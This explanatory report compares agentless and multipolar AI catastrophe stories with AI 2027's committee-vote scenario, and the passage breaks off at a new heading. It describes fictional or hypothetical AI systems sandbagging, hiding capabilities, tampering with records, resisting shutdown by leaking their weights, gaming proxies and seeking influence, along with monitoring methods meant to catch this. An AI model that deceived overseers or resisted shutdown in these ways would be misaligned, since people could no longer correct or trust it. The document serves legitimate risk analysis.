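# AI catastrophe without a decision-maker: multipolar and agentless failure stories compared with scenarios built on leaders' choices

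## What is the difference between a failure someone decides and a failure no one decides?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use "catastrophe" to mean an outcome in which people die out or permanently lose control over their future. In some of the many stories they have written about how that might happen, a few people make a choice that turns out badly. In others, everyone acts reasonably given what everyone else is doing, and the catastrophe happens even though nobody wants it.

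At an AI company, an AI system now does most of the research. The company's safety staff find signs that the system has been lying to them, and a committee of nine meets to decide whether to stop and investigate. They know a rival is a few months behind, and they vote five to four to carry on. The system designs its successor, which ignores its instructions, and within a few years people can no longer correct or switch off the machines that run the economy. The story would have ended differently if one more committee member had voted to stop.

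A freight company lets software plan its routes, then set its prices, then choose its staff, because a competitor that did so undercut it. Its bank, insurer and suppliers do the same. Government offices follow because human officials cannot keep up with the filings. Each step saves money, and most customers are pleased. Thirty years later, no board or parliament understands what the companies are doing, and none can stop them without cutting off its own food and power. A director who had refused at any point would have lost her job, or her firm would have lost its customers to a less scrupulous competitor.

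The committee's story is a *decision-centred scenario*, a story of AI catastrophe in which the outcome depends on identifiable choices by a few people or bodies. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a prominent recent example. The freight company's story is an *agentless story*, in which no single person, organisation or AI system causes or intends the catastrophe.

Despite the name, "agentless" failure stories involve many people and machines taking actions, but no single culprit. Critch (2021) tells several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, the Production Web, automated companies trade with one another until people can neither steer nor stop them. Critch points out that one can blame such an ending on the combined behaviour of many agents or on the competitive pressure that drove them all, and that the two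 descriptions are compatible.

### Four questions that often get merged

People who discuss these stories tend to run together "many AI systems", "slow" and "nobody's doing". They are answers to separate questions.

One distinction is between *unipolar* scenarios, in which a single AI-enabled power dominates, and *multipolar* ones, in which several compete or trade. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one place the idea appears.

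Scenarios also differ in how fast events move. *Takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, might last weeks or decades.

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. This does not guarantee a good outcome, because the owner may want something harmful, or a million owners may each get what they want and together produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

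The last question is whether one actor could have changed the outcome by choosing differently. This is the question that separates the committee from the freight company. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a test, which is to imagine changing one agent's behaviour and ask whether the risk falls. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations it would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

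Scenario planners already treat some of these questions as separate, though related. CFG, a European think tank, started with 25 parameters for a set of AI scenarios. "Clear front-runner" meant that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. "Discontinuous take-off" meant that a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. "Scalable alignment" meant that a known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. CFG then cut the list to nine core parameters, leaving out takeoff speed because it judged that speed matters mostly by making misalignment more likely. None of the nine covers whether a single actor's choice could change the result.

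Three stories show that the answers come in different combinations. The first is a war scenario from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2021 survey of researchers, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In it, AI makes a war between humans worse, and people's deliberate actions bring on the catastrophe. The other two are Critch's. His "flash economy" is a fast version of the Production Web, in which software-run organisations have business dealings with almost every major company within 150 days. In his "flash war", two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation, and one country's attack detector malfunctions.

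| Story | AI powers | Speed | Are the AI systems misaligned? | Could one actor's choice change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's vote | One company in the lead | Fast | Yes | Yes |
| War worsened by AI | Several | Fast or slow | Not necessarily | Yes, the choice to attack |
| Production Web | Several | Slow | Yes | No, as Critch tells it |
| Flash economy | Several | Fast | Yes | No, as Critch tells it |
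| Flash war | Several | Fast | Not necessarily; a malfunction is enough | In part |

The war scenario is multipolar, and people decide it. The flash economy is agentless and takes little more than a year. The flash war is harder to classify. Critch concedes that a more reliable detector, which a single government could buy, would make it less likely. But the mutual threats would remain, and he considers them an essential part of the cause.

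The "No" in the last column assumes that if one actor hadn't taken the step, another would have. The flash economy begins when one fictional company releases bargaining software for anyone to use. If the company had kept the software to itself, the rest of the story would have followed only if someone else had released something similar soon afterwards. The same doubt applies to the committee, whose rival was a few months behind. If the rival would have seen the same evidence and voted the same way, the five-to-four vote made little difference. Much of the disagreement between the two kinds of story is about how likely it is that someone else would take a step that one actor declines to take, and how soon.

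### Where the idea came from

The idea that a disaster can happen without anyone deciding on it predates concern about AI. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) popularised the idea of the tightly coupled system, whose parts depend on one another so closely that a fault in one spreads to the rest before anyone can intervene. Critch adds that tight coupling tends to grow, because engineers often fix problems caused by one tight link by adding another.

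Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the idea from machinery to society. In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he asks who keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. His answer, "Moloch", is a rhetorical name for the situation, because no particular person fits. In 2016 he coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard what humans value. The Production Web recognisably descends from this idea. AI Impacts, a research group, describes the general mechanism: competition selects for whatever behaviour survives well, the result can be bad for every party, and AI may intensify the competition.

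When Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing, analysts sorted the dangers of AI into *accidents*, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and *misuse*, where a person employs it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the faulty machine or the malicious user. They proposed adding a third category, *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations among actors. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped bring on a war that many of those governments entered defensively. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is better as an illustration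 than as proof.

Their other, better documented example is from 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

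The Uber case also shows a problem with the test. If the engineers had left the brake on, that pedestrian would have lived, but every team in the industry would still have been under pressure to make similar trade-offs. Whether an event counts as structural therefore depends on whether one asks about this crash or about crashes like it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, warns in a footnote that a category of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

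Blame doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of failure either. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah says that people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash doesn't qualify by that standard, because the engineers knowingly traded away safety, though it partly qualifies by the counterfactual standard. Strictly speaking, an agentless story has to pass the counterfactual test for the catastrophe as a whole, and it can do so even if several people in it behave badly.

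More recent writers tend to describe the contrast in terms of speed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an overt takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions build up until they cross a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish their scenario from both deliberate misuse and an abrupt grab for power by AI systems, and argue that it doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups such accounts under the label "gradual scenarios". These labels emphasize speed when they should emphasize the absence of a decision-maker. The word "gradual" excludes a flash war, for example, which would happen quickly even though no one decided to start it.

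### The 2021 typology of takeover scenarios

A typology published in 2021 covers seven AI takeover scenarios. It defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The scenarios differ in speed, the number of systems that take over, and the kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "outer" when developers train a system towards the wrong objective, and "inner" when the system ends up with a different objective from the one used in training.

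The two fast scenarios among the seven are the flash economy and one in which a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Four of the five slow scenarios involve many systems. The fifth ends with a single winner, after one system among many buys more computing hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition.

The four slow stories with many AI systems can be ordered by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. In the mildest, the systems pursue crude measures of what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, and there is no definite moment when the loss of control becomes irreversible. In the second, they make the world look good to human judges. In the third, they maximise production, and in the fourth, they pursue arbitrary goals picked up in training. The point of no return comes earlier as the goals get further from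 what people want.

Damaging accidents along the way also become more likely or worse as the stories move from the crime figures to the maximising of production. The storyteller then has to explain why people keep deploying the systems after these accidents, and does so by citing competitive pressure. Some of the stories have to assume more pressure than the world has yet seen. The claim that nobody could have stopped therefore needs the most support in the stories with the clearest warnings.

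The typology has two gaps for the purposes of this report. All seven scenarios involve misaligned systems, so it does not cover a catastrophe in which every AI does what its owner asks. It also includes competitive pressure among its secondary variables but does not record whether one actor's choice could have averted the result.

### What researchers thought likely

The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett belongs to the same period. They carried it out in August 2020 and published an abbreviated version of the results in June 2021. They invited 135 researchers, from leading AI safety and governance organisations and from among independents, and 75 replied. The question was conditional: supposing that AI has caused an existential catastrophe, how likely is it that this scenario was the one? The options were:

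- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in *Superintelligence*;
- many AI systems that developers accidentally train to seek influence, and that later fail catastrophically, from part 2 of Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like";
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of the ones people care about, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future, from part 1 of the same essay;
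- a war between humans that AI makes worse;
- intentional misuse of AI outside such a war;
- any other scenario.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other", but respondents disagreed a good deal. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

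Little of this measures belief in agentless catastrophe. War and misuse result from human decisions, and the two scenarios with hostile or influence-seeking AI result from the AI's decisions. The scenario about easily measured goals comes closest, but its wording excluded any case in which either of those AI takeovers also happens, so respondents who expected slow drift to end in a seizure of power had to count it elsewhere. Critch had not yet published the Production Web, though some of the respondents who put weight on "other" may have had something like it in mind. Most of the alternatives they described had no public write-up.

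The results are now six years old, and the most similar later surveys cover different questions. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees where the field should put more resources. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on human takeover with the help of AI. They leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Both categories involve somebody or something that takes over. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views and had given them memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser partly accepted the first point and thought the memos had less influence than the commenter supposed.

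Agentless stories may get less attention than the other kind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it stems from rogue AI, when slow structural harms also accumulate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to pick the most likely main cause of an AI catastrophe from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%. Kauk cautions that such answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect what people have written. They may therefore indicate which causes get more attention in the literature, but they are almost no evidence of which risks are greater.

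When experts rate competition as a separate risk, they place it near the top. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction.

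With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest drops among the 24 risks in the study. That drop fits poorly with the idea of a race that nobody can slow, although Saeri and colleagues note that risks with a high starting figure had further to fall. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. Developers are poorly placed to act alone, because a company that slows down for safety bears the losses itself while everyone benefits.

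## How does a scenario built on leaders' decisions work?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month up to a committee vote, then describes what happens after each of the two possible results. The vote is the scenario's *branch point*, the moment when a choice determines which ending follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch is about disasters nobody wants, rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

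### From automated research to a leaked memo

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI systems that are good at AI research and use each one to build the next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors track the results with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast the company improves its algorithms with and without AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. By then it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person, and the company's researchers can barely follow the work.

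China's leading AI company, DeepCent, has half as much computing power as OpenBrain. In 2026 China's leaders debate whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, since they expect only one chance. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In August DeepCent is two months behind, and people cite that gap in every later argument about slowing down.

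Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up caring about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. It has no reason to escape, because if it keeps looking trustworthy, OpenBrain will ask it to design its successor, Agent-5, and it can make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

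Then OpenBrain more or less catches it. Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, and the copies get better at some alignment tasks. That would make sense if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes that read the model's internal activity also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and build something more transparent, even if it is less capable.

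The committee gets a choice only because the monitoring happens to catch the scheming. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that in reality such scheming might very plausibly go undetected, in which case there would be no memo and no vote, and events would presumably follow the worse of the two endings.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become, so it amends its contract with the company to set up a joint Oversight Committee.

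### The committee's vote

The committee consists of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. Judging by the vote counts, it has ten members, but the story doesn't name them or say how many come from the company and how many from government. The short summary of *AI 2027* mentions senior Defense Department officials and adds that the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

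The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. A slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

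The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. Two members vote differently, and nothing that happens before the vote accounts for the change. The text attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present when the committee votes to continue.

The reader also knows more than the committee, because the narrator has already said that Agent-4 is misaligned. The members have only circumstantial evidence, so the vote to continue looks more reckless to the reader than it would have looked to them.

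### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-5 understands office politics better than anyone at the company, and it controls what evidence the committee sees. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees.

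In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of keeping control. Agent-5 advises most senior officials, then runs much of the economy and a military build-up, while China's equally misaligned system does the same there. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal that will replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Human leaders celebrate the treaty, but Consensus-1 serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

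For much of 2028 and 2029, life in this ending resembles an agentless story. People are content to lose their jobs, managers go through the motions of managing, and few would resist the machines even if they could. But Agent-5 has been working towards this situation since its creation, whereas the managers in the freight company's story end up in a similar position without anyone having planned it.

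### If the committee votes to slow down

OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers to question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and had hidden this so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and has a progress multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can see it plotting. By January 2028, researchers have used it to develop an aligned successor.

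OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To win it back, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and nobody can change the AI's governing rules without the full committee's approval.

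The caution doesn't last long. In February 2028 the President picks the most aggressive strategy on offer. In April some of the technical staff beg for more time before building the next system, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. This time the AI is aligned, and most people end up much better off.

In this branch, the vote to slow down saves humanity from Agent-4 but leaves its political future to the committee, which has at most twenty members. The summary labels the ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", though in its account most of what the committee does with its power benefits humanity. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the committee must eventually either hand control to democratic institutions or use its AI to get rid of them, and it treats both outcomes as plausible.

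The vote also doesn't stop someone else from taking the step the committee refused. DeepCent builds a misaligned superintelligence in this ending too. People survive because that system is weaker than the American one and agrees to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The committee's restraint works because America has five times its rival's computing power, and the same vote might have achieved much less against an equal rival.

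### How the forecasters wrote the two endings

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They hadn't planned the first ending they finished, in which the committee votes to continue.

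The forecasters wrote the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Starting from the same branch point, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The matching 6–4 votes therefore don't represent even odds, because one ending is a forecast and the other is the most likely route to an outcome they picked in advance.

They say they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending the scenario. They reject many of the choices in both endings, although they think the committee is right to slow down. They promised separate policy proposals, and a plan for a slowdown followed in July 2026. In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

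The committee's vote is one of many decisions in the story, and the only one that the forecasters wrote both ways.

| When | The choice | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Steal OpenBrain's current model, or wait for a better one | China's leaders | Wait |
| February 2027 | Nationalise OpenBrain | The US President | Not yet |
| August 2027 | Negotiate an arms-control treaty for AI | US officials | No |
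| October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee | 6–4, in either direction |
| November 2027, if the committee continues | Accept China's offer of a pause | The US President | No |
| February 2028, if the committee slows down | Hold back, race or compromise | The US President | Race |

Several of these might have worked equally well as the branch point. For example, a treaty in the summer of 2027 would have removed the main argument for keeping Agent-4 in use. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they explored many other branches. The one they chose draws attention to a company's boardroom rather than to diplomacy.

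### The same story with closer rivals

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 a writer working with the AI Futures Project produced a variant in which two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind. The other large change is that Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, so the closer rivals can't explain every difference in the outcome.

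They do explain the early part of the story. All three companies need customers and investors, so they release their systems sooner. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check that is rarely triggered, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it identified the overdose risk but did not report it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, even though OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

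Rivals also give the government a second AI. Elaris sells reliability, so it keeps its model's reasoning readable for some months, even though this slows it down, and ends up with an aligned system called Elara-3. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders the two systems to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but officials judge it more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. He gives up less by doing so than the committee would have in the original story, because he has another advanced model to fall back on.

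Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forming an alliance with DeepCent's model. It now leaks its own weights onto the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America keeps advancing. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer a deal. Humans would keep the Earth, while the Chinese system would get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

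This story is multipolar, with three powerful AI systems and many governments, none of which can dominate the rest. Yet it involves as much deliberate planning as the original. Agent-4 arranges its own theft because it expects OpenBrain to shut it down, and Elara-3 persuades the White House to bargain when its officials would rather ignore the threats. Most of the crisis would not happen without Agent-4's plans, whereas removing any one company from Critch's Production Web would change very little.

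The hospital deaths come closest to an agentless failure, because competition rushed the product to market and training had rewarded speed. Even so, one system had detected the danger and did not report it, and one company was able to change its approach afterwards.

The writer's notes suggest the method itself may favour plots of this kind. A bargain between a few planners is easier to work out in detail than the combined behaviour of thousands of firms. The treaty could have held or collapsed, and the writer let it hold largely because that was easier to model. The writer also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many nations, but ran into problems with both. The final version was much like the original's slowdown ending, and the writer was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

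### The pressures on the people who decide

The decision-makers in *AI 2027* have limited choices. The White House believes that it must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China. OpenBrain has handed Agent-4 its cybersecurity and much of its daily work, so switching the system off would disrupt the company even without a foreign rival. In July 2027 the trailing American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but only once they can no longer compete, and by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

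The public also puts some pressure on leaders to slow down. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. Public anger is one reason the committee slows down in one of the endings.

DeepCent's position in that ending is especially close to an agentless story. The company suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It looks for a quick alignment method that won't hurt performance and finds one that everyone present wrongly thinks will work. A joint slowdown by both countries was still a way out, and China wanted one, but the two governments failed to agree on it.

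Ordinary competition also helps spread the use of Agent-5. In the ending where the committee continues, some officials refuse to use it and lose out to rivals who do, much as the freight company's director would have lost her job. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI has little trouble persuading people to deploy it more widely because they already wanted to.

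## How could people lose influence while every measure improves?

In *AI 2027*, people hand control to an AI system that has planned for it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described two ways people could lose control without a mastermind. In the first, "going out with a whimper", AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets while society drifts away from what people want. In the second, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for themselves, and a crisis gives them the chance to keep it.

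Both stories describe what happens if AI spreads through the economy and nobody solves intent alignment. Christiano told a commenter that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also assumed that takeoff would last some years. He thought that if it were much faster, the same problems would arise inside a single AI company.

### Part I: getting what you can measure

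Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is quick to measure. Helping Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder. No quick result shows whether the help was good, so the helper has to understand why the advice should turn out well.

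Christiano argues that it is already easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their control over resources. In his account, machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. People's discussions about the future they want still have real power to steer society, but he expects them to lose that power as trial and error produces forms of reasoning that outperform human thought.

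People try to direct these methods by choosing a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Profit is a fair proxy for value to customers as long as the easiest way to make money is to sell people things they want. Christiano suggests that profitable strategies will eventually consist mostly of manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. In his scenario, investors who try to use their profits to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

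### Policing by reported crime

Christiano also mentions police forces that try to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. He gives only the beginning and end of the example, so the numbers used here to illustrate the middle are invented. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year, and victims report 60% of them. The police buy software to reduce reported crime. It predicts where burglars will strike and sends patrols there. Crime and reports of crime both fall by a tenth, so the better figures reflect a real improvement.

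The software keeps experimenting. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson suggested that it might try making the crime-report form longer. If the new form puts off a quarter of the people who would have reported a crime, it reduces reported crime more than the patrols do and costs almost nothing.

| Strategy | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
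| Better patrols | 9,000 | 60% | 5,400 |
| Longer form | 10,000 | 45% | 4,500 |

The police chose reported crime because it had risen and fallen with actual crime in the past, when nobody was using the form to keep reports down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the mistake formally. If M is the measure and V is what people value, a positive correlation between M and V in past data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V.

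Someone soon notices the form, and the police shorten it. They also start surveying residents about how safe they feel, so the software learns to publicise arrests and play down bad news. The police then add a penalty for misleading statements and bring in auditors. Each repair works for a while, and Christiano accepts that people will keep up for some time by improving their measures and banning particular abuses.

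Once the system becomes too complicated for people to work out the next repair, the police need AI to design the audits. They have to choose between designs using a result they can measure, such as the number of scandals that come to light over five years. That measure has the same weakness as the first one, over a longer period. In Christiano's ending, the police hide their failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens, while people report feeling safer than ever.

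Nobody in the police wanted this, and the software can cause it without wanting power. It is also hard to say when things went wrong. In Christiano's account, people really do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether life is getting better. Looking prosperous is itself one of the targets, so people get little warning from the figures. Many others sense that something is wrong and support reform, but don't know what to change. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

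### Why people might keep up

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why AI should make this worse, since organisations already chase what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not struggle with hard-to-measure goals, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. His argument therefore depends on how developers train their systems, and better training methods would weaken it.

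Other commenters thought people had more defences than the story accounts for. Rohin Shah somewhat expected the problem in part I to solve itself, because people would use AI to improve their own reasoning. Jan Kulveit, later the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals, in which case good enough proxies could represent them.

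Hobson used the report form to argue for optimism. The software's first tricks would be crude, and people would catch them. It would have to go through many rounds of getting caught before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and each scandal would make buyers warier. He expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

Whether he is right depends on what the software learns from being caught. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano considers an AI system that disables a server and gets a low score for it. Training might teach the system to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only when nobody will ever be able to lower its score. Both lessons fit the training data, and he says it is unclear which one a system would learn.

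### Part II: systems that seek influence

Christiano's second story begins with things that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If nothing suppresses or outcompetes them, they gradually come to dominate the systems they are part of.

Training could produce AI systems like this by accident. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that score well. A system whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the very long run could work out that a good score now will help it get paperclips later. It would then do the task well, and developers would keep it. They couldn't use the score alone to distinguish it from a system whose goal is just to do the task.

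Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for many goals, few of which are the goal developers intend. One reason for comfort is that training changes systems gradually, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to raise its score by scheming. But if its understanding of the goal is still imperfect by then, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a better understanding would. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

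Testing AI systems for good behaviour may not reveal which ones seek influence. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, an influence-seeking system will work hard to seem honest. To catch it, an overseer has to understand more than the system does. Once AI systems can outthink people, the overseers have to be AI systems too, and their training may also have favoured influence-seeking. Kulveit suggested that seeking influence might take extra computation, so developers could discourage it by penalising computation. He didn't know whether this would keep working as systems grew more capable.

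### From a local shock to a general breakdown

Influence-seeking systems gain influence at first by being useful. They earn money for their owners and give policy advice that seems sensible. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals its customers' money and disappears. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

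In time, society depends on so many AI systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure" and expects it to begin during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems malfunction, which exposes others to conditions unlike those in their training, and some of those fail too. People panic and make things worse. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from their position after the collapse than from cooperating with existing institutions, so they stop cooperating. People could rebuild after an ordinary industrial disaster, but here they are left with powerful systems they probably can't remove. In a quieter version, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore orders.

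Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that many commanders seized power without much coordination in China's warlord era. Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario because he found it too vague about, for instance, whether AI systems must control the armed forces before a breakdown becomes irreversible.

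Christiano's later talk partly answers Ngo's first point. An AI system that rebels alone loses, because the others help people to stop it. If enough others rebel too, it does better by joining them. There are therefore two stable states, in which either all the systems behave or all of them rebel, because each expects the rest to do the same. A war could move the systems from behaving to rebelling by making it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. Each system that rebels then makes rebelling more attractive to the next. The systems need no prior agreement, much as people can join a revolt once they see it succeeding. Christiano called his conclusions fairly plausible rather than very likely, and put their probability at "tens of percent".

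Part II therefore involves a kind of agency that part I lacks, because the breakdown requires AI systems that seek power and choose when to act. The policing software in part I could do all its damage without any interest in power. The story in part II still has no central villain, since there are many such systems and stopping any one of them would probably change little, but some of the systems did intend what happened.

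### The missing armies

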